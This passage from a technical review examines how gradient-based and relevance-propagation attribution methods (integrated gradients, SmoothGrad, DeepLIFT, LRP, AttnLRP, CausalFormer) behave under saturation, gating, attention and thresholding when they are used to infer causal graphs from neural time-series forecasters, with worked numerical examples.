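where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and zero otherwise. The function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although the output would have been 0 instead of 1 if x had been 0. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give the right answer. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and zero on the second half, so its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

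Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a harder case with two inputs, which amounts to

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and both gradients are zero. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough to keep it there, so a method that perturbs one input at a time would miss both, however large its steps. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero moves both inputs together and gives each a score of 0.5. A forecaster could learn such a function if either of two sensors were enough to signal an approaching fault.

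### A steep switch beside a gentle slope

A single flat point need not matter for a causal graph, since researchers average over many samples and some of them may fall where the function is steep. To see how far this helps, take

y = tanh(50·x₁) + 0.2·x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs. The first term is close to −1 when x₁ is negative and close to +1 when it is positive, with a steep rise in between. It accounts for about 96% of the variance of y, so x₁ is clearly the stronger cause.

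The table compares the mean absolute value of each score. The finite difference uses the step of Huang and colleagues, about 0.16 here. SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.65, about 10% of the range of a thousand normal values. Integrated gradients uses a baseline of zero.

| Score | x₁ | x₂ | Samples in which x₁ scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.5% |
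| Finite difference | 0.79 | 0.20 | 16% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.20 | 78% |
| Gradient times input | 0.011 | 0.16 | 3% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.16 | 99.7% |

The mean gradient ranks the inputs correctly, but nearly all of x₁'s average comes from the 5.5% of samples in which x₁ lies within 0.07 of zero. In the other samples its gradient is below 0.2, and usually far below. With only 20 samples, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none fell in the steep region, and x₂ would then rank above x₁. With 1,000 samples, the average for x₁ would have a standard error of about 0.16, which is small enough to get the order right.

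Ranking the inputs within each sample before averaging removes this protection. Wang and colleagues tried this with their relevance scores and found that average ranks were less noisy than average scores on their test data. With plain gradients in this example, ranking would put x₁ second in about 95% of samples. If the threshold rule then kept only one parent, it would drop x₁, the stronger cause.

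Gradient times input reverses the order even after averaging over unlimited data. The gradient for x₁ is large only where x₁ is close to zero, so the score multiplies large gradients by values close to zero. If the switch were at x₁ = 1 instead, the average score for x₁ would be about 0.48, well above that for x₂. The failure is therefore most likely when a switch lies near the mean of a standardized series, which is a natural place for one. Wang and colleagues got low accuracy on simulated processes built from sums of sigmoids, which have flat regions of the same kind, though saturation may not be the only reason.

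When a prediction jumps by J as the input crosses a value c, the mean absolute gradient is about J·p(c), where p(c) is the probability density of the input at c. Here that is 2 · 0.40 = 0.80. The average therefore depends on how often the data fall near the switch, and hardly at all on how often they lie on either side of it. Suppose x₁ measures a machine that is either off or running, so that its values cluster around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The prediction still changes by 2 whenever the machine switches on or off, but the mean gradient for x₁ falls below 0.0001. Averaging protects against saturation only if some samples land in the steep region.

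A steeper switch makes the average less reliable. Raising the factor from 50 to 500 leaves the mean gradient at 0.80, but x₁ then has the larger gradient in only 0.7% of samples. The gradient energy rises from about 27 to about 270, and it grows without limit as the switch gets steeper. In the limit, tanh becomes a step from −1 to +1. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the step, where it is undefined, so a computer would almost certainly return zero for every sample.

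A true step therefore breaks the theorem's smoothness condition. The proof relies on the integral of the slope, and a jump adds nothing to that integral. Integrated gradients fail for the same reason, so Sundararajan and colleagues require the function to be continuous. A finite difference with a fixed step size still works because it straddles the jump in some samples, and its average for x₁ remains 0.79. Networks built from ReLUs or sigmoids are continuous, so a network trained on such a process would learn a steep ramp in place of the step. The gradient energy would then depend largely on how steep the ramp became during training.

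### Gates and attention

Flat regions are common in sequence models even when the process being modelled has no switches. Many recurrent networks control their memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal. Suppose part of a prediction is g(z)·x, where the gate g is a sigmoid function of z. Its derivative is g with respect to x and x·g·(1 − g) with respect to z. When the gate is at 0.99, the derivative with respect to x is 0.99, but the factor g·(1 − g) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a half-open gate. The variable that opened the gate therefore gets almost no credit. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier version of the work by Shrikumar and colleagues, gives the vanishing gradients of gated memory units as a reason to look beyond gradients.

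*Temporal Functional Circuits* (Mysore, 2026) describes a forecaster that adds a gated nonlinear correction to a linear prediction. A training penalty pushes the gates toward zero, and across seven datasets the average gate value at the shortest forecast horizon was between 0.02 and 0.14. When a gate is closed, the inputs to the correction have near-zero gradients through it, whatever their values. These gradients are accurate for inputs that only supply the correction, but an input that keeps the gate closed also gets a near-zero gradient, even though it is suppressing the correction.

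Mysore also ranked the network's internal connections by their gradient-weighted contribution and by the range of values each could output. On weather data, deleting the connections with the largest ranges damaged the forecasts 20 times as much as deleting those with the largest gradient-weighted contributions. Saturation could explain the gap, but the experiment did not isolate its effect, and it ranked internal connections rather than inputs.

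Attention has a similar weakness. A transformer computes a score for each past position, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (the softmax function), and takes a weighted average of the positions' values. If one position has a weight of 0.99, the derivative of that weight with respect to its own score is 0.99 · 0.01, or about 0.01. The output is then highly sensitive to the value at that position but barely sensitive to the inputs that determined where the network attends. For example, a network might read a river gauge at lag 3 in wet seasons and at lag 7 in dry ones. The gauge would have a clear gradient, but the variable that identifies the season might have almost none.

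The tanh example is a small attention layer. It has two positions with values +1 and −1, whose scores differ by 100·x₁, so the weighted average is exactly tanh(50·x₁).

### Larger steps, smoothing and differences

The easiest remedy is to take larger steps in a finite difference. In the table, a step of 0.16 raises the share of samples in which x₁ ranks first from 5.5% to 16%, with almost no change in the average. Wang and colleagues shifted each input by a full standard deviation when they checked their scores against interventions on the network. In the tanh example, a shift of that size would rank x₁ first in a little over a third of samples. But a large step in one input, with all the others fixed, may produce a combination that never occurs in the data. Larger steps also do not help when two inputs saturate the output together.

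SmoothGrad changes all the inputs at once. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging the signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network. Averaging their absolute values does not, and this difference matters for false arrows. In the earlier forecaster with the spurious wobble 0.05·sin(20·X1(t−2)), adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and averaging the signed gradients would shrink the wobble's gradient by a factor of about 3,000 and leave the true sensitivity of 0.5 unchanged. Averaging absolute values would hardly reduce the wobble's score.

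Adding noise has drawbacks besides the extra passes. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's image maps to copies that fall outside the valid range of inputs. Time series pose a further problem because neighboring values are usually similar, while the added noise is usually independent from one step to the next. In the three-variable chain, X1 typically changes by about 1.0 between steps. Noise at 10% of its range would raise that to about 2.3, so SmoothGrad would average the network's responses to histories much rougher than any in the training data.

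Integrated gradients deal with saturation most directly, provided that the sum has enough points. Take x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 in the tanh example, with a baseline of zero. The correct score for x₁ is 1. With 20 evenly spaced points, the sum that Sundararajan and colleagues give comes to only 0.07, because all the points lie beyond the steepest part of the rise. With 300 points it comes to 0.92. They recommend adding up the scores, comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′), and using more points if the two disagree, which would catch this error. But with 100 target series, using 300 points requires 30,000 backward passes per window.

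Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, needs only one backward pass per prediction, once a forward pass has recorded how each unit responds to a reference input. It replaces each nonlinear unit's derivative with the change in the unit's output from its reference value, divided by the change in its input. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with a reference of zero, the ReLU's ratio is 1/2 and the score for x is 1. In the tanh example, DeepLIFT gives x₁ the same score as integrated gradients do. Relevance propagation also changes the rules of the backward pass, and how well it handles saturation depends on which rules it uses.

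Sundararajan and colleagues object that such ratios do not obey the chain rule. As a result, two networks that compute the same function in different ways can get different DeepLIFT scores, which cannot happen with gradients or integrated gradients. This is a serious drawback for causal discovery because the graph could change with details of the network that do not affect any forecast.

### Choosing a baseline for a time series

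DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both require a reference input. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing one based on what you want to measure differences against. For image models, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image, which contains no objects. Forecasting models have no such obvious reference, because every history, including a flat one, is evidence about what comes next.

The baseline is usually zero, which for standardized series means a history in which every variable stays at its mean. Real data seldom look like that, and for the machine that is either off or running, even a single reading at the mean would be unrealistic. Sarpong and Commey point out that a line from such a baseline may begin outside the support of the data, where training has not constrained the gradients. The scores would then partly reflect the network's behavior on inputs that never occur.

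The factor xⱼ − x′ⱼ causes another difficulty, since an input that equals its baseline always scores zero. If rainfall is zero on 90% of days and the baseline is also zero, rainfall scores zero on those days, even when the lack of rain is why the model forecasts low river levels. A baseline that holds each series at its most recent value, which one might choose for data with trends, would give every input at lag 1 a score of zero, so the graph could not contain any arrows at that lag.

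Flat baselines fail altogether with a popular design, used in Mysore's forecaster, that rescales each window to mean zero and variance one, makes its prediction, and then reverses the rescaling. Moving the input along a line toward a flat history only shrinks the fluctuations in the window, and the rescaling undoes the shrinkage. The inner network therefore receives the same input along the whole path, except very near the baseline, where the fluctuations nearly vanish. This makes the gradient constant, so integrated gradients reduce to the gradient times the distance from the baseline, with no protection against saturation. The completeness check would not reveal the problem, because the scores still add up correctly. When another series acts through a saturated unit, the missing credit goes to the target's own past, through the mean and variance used in the rescaling.

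Using real windows as baselines avoids this, because the shape of the history then changes along the line. Sarpong and Commey describe a version called expected gradients, which draws both the baseline window and the position along the line at random and averages the results:

EGⱼ = E[(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ].

The scores then add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline windows, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows for random baselines in general. In the tanh example, x₁ still scores 0.99. Averaging over baseline windows is probably the best default for a forecaster, but it usually takes many draws, and the points between two real windows may be unrealistic. For example, the midpoint between two seasonal waves with opposite phases is a flat line. Drawing baselines from the same season or operating state would reduce this problem, but the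 scores would then leave out the effect of differences between seasons or states.

Even a well-chosen baseline corrects only the way the scores describe the network. Mysore tested integrated gradients on a simulated series with two true lags:

x(t) = 0.6·x(t−3) + 0.25·x(t−12) + noise.

The process is linear, so it has no flat regions, yet integrated gradients reached an AUPRC of only 0.53, against roughly 0.07 for guessing. On the weather data, the same kind of score did identify inputs that the network relied on. Masking the top five raised the squared error by 104%, compared with 3% for inputs chosen at random.

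## Relevance propagation through recurrent networks and transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a prediction among the inputs in one backward pass. It needs no explicit reference history and takes about as much computation as a plain gradient. But the user has to choose a rule for sharing relevance through each kind of operation in the network, and different rules can produce different graphs from the same forecaster.

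### Sharing a prediction layer by layer

The prediction itself serves as the relevance of the output unit. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit i has the value xᵢ and the weight from i to j is wᵢⱼ, the contribution is xᵢ·wᵢⱼ. Unit j's total before its activation function is zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢ·wᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where bⱼ is a constant called the bias. The basic rule, known as the ε-rule, is

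Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢ·wᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ,

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With no biases and ε close to zero, the shares of each unit add up to 1, so every layer holds the same total relevance. This property is called conservation.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 4x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the inputs contribute 6 and −2 to h₁, so h₁ = 4. They contribute −2 and 4 to h₂, so h₂ = 2. The output is 8 − 2 = 6, so h₁ has a relevance of 8 and h₂ has a relevance of −2. x₁ receives 8·(6/4) = 12 from h₁ and −2·(−2/2) = 2 from h₂, for a total of 14. x₂ receives −4 from each unit, for a total of −8. The two scores add up to the prediction of 6.

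The α-β rule distributes α times a unit's relevance among the positive contributions to that unit and −β times its relevance among the negative ones. Setting α − β = 1 conserves total relevance when a unit has contributions of both signs. The z⁺-rule is the case where α = 1 and β = 0, so negative contributions receive no relevance.

| Rule | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
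| ε-rule | 14 | −8 | 6 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 30 | −24 | 6 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

All three rules conserve total relevance, so conservation is weak evidence that the individual scores are right. The z⁺-rule assigns x₂ zero relevance, although a small increase in x₂ would lower the prediction by eight times as much.

The z⁺-rule can also indicate a dependence that does not exist. The function y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂) equals x₁ whenever both inputs are positive. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the ε-rule correctly assigns relevance 2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The z⁺-rule assigns them 1.33 and 0.67 because it leaves out the negative second term, which cancels x₂. A graph of this network's dependencies could therefore contain a false arrow even if the network had learned the process perfectly.

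### When relevance equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network without biases, the ε-rule gives the same scores as gradient times input when ε is close to zero. To see why, suppose that in some layer each unit's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the prediction with respect to that activation. This is true at the output, where the derivative is 1. An active ReLU unit has an activation of zⱼ, so dividing its relevance by zⱼ leaves just the derivative. The rule then becomes

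Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂y/∂hⱼ,

with the sum running over active units. By the chain rule this is xᵢ·∂y/∂xᵢ, so the equality carries down to the next layer. Inactive units have an activation of zero and pass on no relevance. In the example, the gradients are 7 and −8, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 14 and −8.

If zⱼ includes the bias, as in the formula above, the inputs still receive gradient times input, but the bias keeps its share, so the inputs' scores no longer add up to the prediction. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) mention that one can instead divide the bias's share equally among the inputs or leave the bias out of the calculation. Either alternative restores the total but generally changes the scores.

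So on ReLU networks the ε-rule has the same saturation problem as gradient times input. In the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU is inactive, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and x receives none.

The result is different for smooth activation functions such as tanh. The usual choice is the identity rule, which passes a unit's relevance through its activation function unchanged. This is equivalent to replacing the function's derivative with the ratio of its output to its input. In the earlier function y = tanh(50·x₁) + 0.2·x₂, the ratio stays well above zero where the derivative is nearly zero. The relevance of x₁ is then tanh(50·x₁), whose average absolute value is about 0.99, compared with 0.16 for x₂.

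The identity rule is less safe with sigmoid units, whose output is 0.5 when their input is zero. If two normally distributed inputs feed such a unit, their contributions sometimes nearly cancel, and the rule then divides a relevance that is not small by a total close to zero. Without ε, the average absolute relevance would be infinite, so the score depends on the arbitrary choice of ε. ReLU, tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) avoid this problem because their outputs go to zero along with their inputs.

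### Gates in recurrent cells

The ε-rule covers sums, but recurrent cells also multiply. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, updates its memory c by

c(t) = forget gate · c(t−1) + input gate · candidate,

where the candidate is new content computed from the latest inputs and the previous state.

In 2017, Leila Arras and colleagues extended LRP to LSTMs by treating the gates as fixed weights, so all the relevance of a product goes to the signal and none to the gate. If the old memory is 2 with a forget gate of 0.9, and the candidate is 0.4 with an input gate of 0.5, the two terms that add up to the new memory are 1.8 and 0.2. The old memory receives 90% of the new memory's relevance and the candidate 10%. Repeating this at every step carries relevance back to earlier inputs.

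This rule is stable and conserves relevance, but it has a serious drawback for causal discovery. Let

Y(t) = σ(Z(t−1)) · X(t−1) + noise,

where σ is the sigmoid function and X and Z are independent standard normal series. An LSTM could learn this by letting Z control the input gate while X supplies the candidate. Z would then receive no relevance in any sample, however much data there was, even though it is a parent of Y. Gradient energy would find both parents, at about 0.29 for X and 0.045 for Z.

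Splitting each product's relevance equally between its two factors restores the missing arrow. But if Z is the gate's only input, Z and X get identical relevance in every sample, so the scores no longer show that the network is more sensitive to X.

Plain gradients assign little attribution to an LSTM gate when it is almost fully open or closed, and the signal-takes-all rule assigns it none at any setting. Anyone who uses this rule to draw a graph from an LSTM should therefore check for missing gate variables, for instance with gradients or by perturbing the inputs.

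### Attention, softmax and layer normalization

Attention also multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the inputs. Gradient times input assigns the whole product to each factor, so it counts the product twice.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022), by Ameen Ali and colleagues, identifies attention and layer normalization as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable. Their remedy for attention resembles the LSTM rule, since it treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. Later papers call this method CP-LRP.

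Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a set of units and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the units hardly changes the result, so the slope in that direction is close to zero. Gradient times input sums to this slope, so with a variance of 1 and the usual stabilizing constant of 10⁻⁶, only about a millionth of the relevance would reach the inputs. Ali and colleagues therefore treat the standard deviation as a constant, and Achtibat and colleagues show that the same rule follows from expanding the function around zero.

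Achtibat and colleagues also let relevance flow into the attention weights. Their method, AttnLRP, splits each product equally between weight and value, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax function. If zᵢ is the score of position i and sᵢ the weight that softmax gives it, the rule is

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · Σⱼ R(sⱼ)).

Propagating relevance through the softmax does not conserve it. Softmax gives each of the N positions a weight of 1/N even when all the scores are zero, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that this default output should absorb part of the relevance, as a bias term does.

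One test of AttnLRP removes words from a text in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measures the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means the relevance scores better predict which words affect the output. For next-word prediction with the language model LLaMA 2-7b, the area was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 for CP-LRP, 4.05 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for gradient times input.

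A different test favored CP-LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared relevance with the change in output when one word at a time was masked. On short movie reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. This test is not decisive either, because removing one word at a time can miss inputs that substitute for each other. Still, the disagreement between the tests makes it hard to call either method better in general.

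You and colleagues also proved that the equal split can give different relevances for the same function. For x₁·x₂·x₃ at the values 2, 3 and 4, the relevances are 6, 6 and 12 if the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, but 12, 6 and 6 if it first multiplies x₂ by x₃. The AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79 between two attention networks without softmax that computed identical outputs in a different order.

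The effect can be much larger. Take the earlier two-position attention layer that computes tanh(50·x₁), with values of +1 and −1 and scores of 50·x₁ and −50·x₁. CP-LRP gives x₁ zero relevance, because x₁ affects only the attention weights. For AttnLRP, call the first weight a. The product rule gives the two weights relevances of a/2 and −(1 − a)/2, and the softmax rule turns these into

R(x₁) = 100 · x₁ · a · (1 − a),

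which is exactly half of gradient times input.

| How the network computes tanh(50·x₁) | Rule | Mean absolute relevance of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| One tanh unit | ε-rule with identity rule | 0.99 |
| Two-position attention | CP-LRP | 0 |
| Two-position attention | AttnLRP | 0.006 |

The relevance of x₂ is 0.16 in all three cases. A graph that keeps only the strongest parent would therefore contain x₁ or x₂ depending on how the network computes the function. Relevance propagation corrects for saturation in a tanh unit, but not in attention.

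*Revisiting LRP* argues that existing rules for transformers lose relevance because they ignore the positional encoding, the part of a network's input that marks where each item stands in the sequence. Whether to include such relevance is also a question for a forecaster that marks each value with its lag and series, like that of Wang and colleagues. These markers are constant for a given series and lag. Adding their relevance might describe the prediction more completely, but it might also give a high score to a series whose values hardly matter. For causal discovery, it is probably better to report the markers' relevance separately.

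The implementation of LRP can matter as much as the theory. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations for transformers applied the rules only in the attention blocks, not in the feed-forward blocks. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which needs no separate code for each architecture because it works on the record of elementary operations that automatic differentiation already keeps. This would make LRP easier to apply to unusual forecasting models, but it doesn't remove the dependence on the order of multiplication.

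### CausalFormer's regression relevance propagation

Kong, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a transformer and a propagation method together in *CausalFormer*. For each pair of series, a separate filter (kernel) summarizes the past of one series for predicting the other. An attention matrix with one entry per pair then weights these summaries, and a feed-forward network turns the result into predictions. A source series may also contribute its current value, so the model allows same-step effects between different series.

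To find the causes of series i, the method starts with a relevance of 1 at output i and 0 at all the others. Using 1 instead of the prediction puts all samples on the same scale. Relevance then moves down by the rule

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢ · (∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ) · Rⱼ / fⱼ(x),

where fⱼ is output j of the layer. It stops at the attention matrix, which indicates which series matter, and at the kernels, which indicate the delay. In the last step, gradient modulation, Kong and colleagues multiply each relevance by the absolute gradient, average over the attention heads and set negative results to zero. A clustering step then selects the edges.

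The calculation is simpler than it looks. Between the attention matrix and the output there are only linear layers and leaky ReLUs (which have a small positive slope for negative inputs), so the proof given above applies. For one attention head and one prediction x̂, an attention weight a has the relevance a·(∂x̂/∂a)/x̂. After modulation, its score is

a · (∂x̂/∂a)² / x̂ if ∂x̂/∂a is positive, and 0 if it is negative,

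assuming that x̂ is positive. So the method is a form of gradient times input, with an extra factor of the gradient and a sign filter.

Kong and colleagues rescale the data so that the values lie above a positive threshold, because the relevance calculation divides by x̂. For standardized data, predictions often pass close to zero, where the relevance would become very large and change sign.

But the rescaling makes the sign filter risky. Suppose a series B lowers the target, as in Y(t) = 5 + 0.5·A(t−1) − 0.5·B(t−1) + noise, with A and B always positive. If the network represents this in the obvious way, with a negative kernel for B, increasing the attention on B lowers the prediction. The gradient is then negative in every sample and B's score is always zero, although B influences Y as strongly as A does. Kong and colleagues justify the filter by saying that it disregards non-causal relations,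 but here it discards a causal one. Taking absolute values would avoid this error.

They also let biases absorb relevance, reasoning that a bias can represent causes outside the recorded data. But a bias is constant, so it can capture at most the average effect of a hidden variable. The relevance it absorbs also depends on where the rescaling puts zero.

Relevance does not pass through the attention matrix to the inputs that determine it. Kong and colleagues argue that the layers below cannot represent causal relations because they process each series separately. This is true of the layers themselves, but the network compares their outputs across series to compute the attention weights. Relevance propagation would therefore miss a series that affects the prediction only by changing those weights, much as it misses the gate variable in an LSTM.

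### Relevance as a stand-in for gradient energy

Wang and colleagues describe mean absolute relevance as a "monotone proxy" for gradient energy, meaning that the two should rank inputs in the same order. In general this is not so. Let

f = x₁ + 0.6·x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 3. The gradient energies are 1 and 0.36, so x₁ ranks first. The relevances are x₁ and 0.6·x₂, whose mean absolute values are 0.80 and 1.44, so x₂ ranks first.

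Neither ranking is wrong, and they conflict only if one is used in place of the other. Gradient energy measures the effect of a one-unit change in the input, and relevance reflects how much the input typically moves the prediction.

Standardizing every series, as Wang and colleagues do, removes the disagreement in this example. The coefficients become 1 and 1.8, the gradient energies become 1 and 3.24, and both measures rank x₂ first. For a linear model with normal inputs, standardizing always makes the rankings agree, because both measures then increase with the size of the coefficient.

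Standardizing the inputs does not help when their distributions have different shapes. Suppose x₁ is a machine state that equals +1 or −1 equally often, and x₂ records whether it rained, which happened on 10% of days. After standardizing, x₂ is 3 on rainy days and −1/3 on dry ones, so its mean absolute value is 0.6, compared with 1 for x₁. For f = x₁ + 1.5·x₂, the gradient energies of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 2.25, but their relevances are 1 and 0.9.

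Nonlinear functions cause larger reversals, even when the inputs are standardized. In the tanh example, gradient energy ranks x₁ far above x₂. Relevance scores from a ReLU network that closely approximates the function would reverse this order, because they are close to gradient times input.

Wang and colleagues found that relevance correlated highly with the effects of interventions on the network, more so for linear data than for nonlinear data. This supports relevance as a rough guide to what the network uses. But a high correlation over all candidate arrows can come mainly from separating strong inputs from irrelevant ones. Relevance may still be wrong for the weaker parents, which a threshold is most likely to affect.

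Standardizing also sets a single zero point for the whole recording. If an input series rises steadily, its standardized values run from about −1.7 to 1.7, so even with a constant coefficient its relevance would be large at the beginning and end and almost zero in the middle. A researcher who drew a separate graph for each period might conclude that the causal link had weakened and then recovered, even though the plain sensitivities would not change.

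### Rules that barely depend on later layers

The z⁺-rule has another weakness, which grows with depth. *When Explanations Lie* (2019), by Leon Sixt and colleagues, examines LRP and several related methods and finds that all except DeepLIFT produce explanations that are nearly independent of the network's later layers. The finding applies to rules that favor positive contributions, but not to the ε-rule on ReLU networks, where the scores equal gradient times input.

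Under the z⁺-rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units below in non-negative shares that add up to 1. Each layer therefore takes weighted averages, and repeated averaging removes the differences between starting points. Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 60% of its relevance to the first unit below and 40% to the second, while the other passes on 30% and 70%. After four layers, the first input receives 43.3% of the relevance if it all starts in the first unit, and 42.5% if it all starts in the second.

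This is a serious problem for a network that forecasts many series together, because the targets share most of the network and differ mainly in how the last layer uses its output. After enough averaging, all the targets would get almost the same relevance map, and so almost the same parents. Recurrent networks are especially prone to this, since a window of 20 steps acts like 20 layers. Residual connections, which copy values past a layer, slow the averaging. If half the relevance bypassed each layer this way, the difference after four layers would be 18 percentage points instead of 0.8.

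LRP's developers have defended it against a related criticism. A common check randomizes a network's upper layers and counts a change in the explanation in the method's favor. Binder, Weber and colleagues show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that this check favors noisy explanations, because a map of random numbers changes completely each time. Several versions of LRP did poorly on it but outperformed gradients and integrated gradients when they blurred parts of an image and measured the effect on the output. They add that an explanation should partly survive randomization, since an input that the lower layers ignore stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do.

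These are good reasons not to rank methods by the randomization check alone, but they do not refute the averaging argument, which implies that two outputs will have similar maps even if they depend on different inputs.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) present the insensitivity as partly an advantage in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. They prove that scores under the α-β rule stay within limits that do not depend on the size of the network's weights. If relevance starts at 1 and β is 0, every score lies between 0 and 1, so averages over independent samples converge at a predictable rate. With β = 1 and four layers, the guaranteed range is 192 times as wide, and the same guarantee needs about 37,000 times as many samples. Stable averages are useful, but the scores can still be the same for every target.

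*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that earlier theories of such behavior explain known oddities without predicting new ones. The averaging argument does at least predict that the maps become more alike as networks get deeper.

One proposed remedy is to make the outputs compete. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a version of LRP that keeps an input's positive score for an output only if it is at least as high as that input's scores for all other outputs, and a negative score only if it is at least as low. This makes sense for image classes, which exclude one another. But in a forecaster, one series may drive many others, and competition would usually keep only its strongest arrow.

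A simpler precaution is to use a signed rule and compare the maps of different targets. If the maps are nearly identical, perturbing a few inputs shows whether the forecasts for those targets also respond in the same way. If the forecasts respond differently, the similarity between the maps comes from the propagation rule, not the network.

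## From scores to a graph: averaging and thresholds

With 10 series, a window of 5 lags and 1,000 samples, an attribution method returns 500,000 scores, one for each combination of sample, target, input series and lag. Averaging over the samples leaves 500 candidate arrows for a lag-resolved graph, and combining the lags leaves 100 for a summary graph. A threshold rule then selects the arrows to draw. Each step can add or remove arrows, even though the network stays the same.

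### Averaging over samples

Suppose a model's prediction is f = x₁·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs. The sensitivity to x₁ is x₂, whose positive and negative values cancel on average, so its mean is zero. Its mean absolute value is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and its mean square is 1. A graph based on signed averages would have no arrows, although the prediction depends entirely on the two inputs.

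Wang and colleagues avoid this error by taking absolute values before averaging. Huang and colleagues' formulas, as written, average signed differences over the training samples and only then take absolute values, so a pure interaction like x₁·x₂ would disappear from their graph.

Signed averages do have the advantage of cancelling roughness in the network. The earlier forecaster with the spurious term 0.05·sin(20·X1(t−2)) has a signed average gradient of practically zero for that term, while the absolute average is 0.64, higher than the 0.5 of the true arrow. Computing both averages is therefore useful. If the absolute average is large and the signed one is near zero, the input either takes part in a real interaction or contributes only a spurious wobble, and a larger perturbation can distinguish the two. Shifting X1(t−2) by any amount changes the sine term by at most 0.1, whereas the effect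 of shifting x₁ in the product grows with the size of the shift.

Squaring gives more weight to rare, strong effects. Suppose one input has a sensitivity of 10 in 1% of samples and zero in the rest, while another has a constant sensitivity of 0.5. The mean absolute sensitivities are 0.1 and 0.5, but the gradient energies are 1 and 0.25, so the order reverses. Ranking the inputs within each sample has the opposite effect, as in the earlier tanh example. Squaring is a reasonable choice for finding causes that act rarely, but a few badly fitted samples can dominate the average.

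### Combining lags

A summary graph needs one score per pair of series. Signed scores are again risky here. If a target responds to the change in an input, its sensitivities might be 0.5 at lag 1 and −0.5 at lag 2, which add up to zero. (The signed sum is the effect of raising the input's whole history by one unit, and a constant shift does not alter the changes.)

Absolute scores can be combined across lags by taking either their maximum or their sum or mean. Suppose the window has 20 lags, a true parent scores 0.5 at one of them, and estimation noise contributes 0.03 everywhere else. The maximum is 0.5 for the parent and 0.03 for an irrelevant series, while the means are 0.054 and 0.03, which are much harder to separate. A sum or mean works better when a parent acts weakly over many lags, because it adds up effects that would be hard to detect one at a time. The sum and the mean rank the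 series identically, but if a parent acts at a single lag, its mean shrinks as the window gets longer, so a threshold chosen for 5 lags may be too strict for 20.

*A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework* presents GCD, which uses the mean. Huang and colleagues use the maximum and take its lag as the arrow's delay. Kong and colleagues also choose the delay by the highest score, so both methods give only one delay to a series that acts at lags 2 and 7.

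Scores at different lags may not be comparable. Wang and colleagues found that their transformer tended to give the most recent time steps more relevance, even when the true parents were further back. A single threshold for all lags would then tend to produce false arrows at lag 1.

### One score matrix, three graphs

Consider an invented process with four series and five arrows: A→B, C→B, B→C, A→D and C→D. B and C drive each other, and A has no parents. After averaging and combining lags, a trained network gives these scores:

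| Target | from A | from B | from C | from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

None of the scores is exactly zero, as is usual for a trained network. Even a linear regression between two unrelated standardized series of 1,000 samples gives an average absolute coefficient of about 0.025. The matrix also contains a ranking error, since the false arrow from B to D scores slightly higher than the true one from A to D.

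Write S(i,j) for the score of source j for target i. Wang and colleagues' main rule, top-k per target, keeps the k highest scores in each row. Huang and colleagues divide each row by its maximum and keep j if

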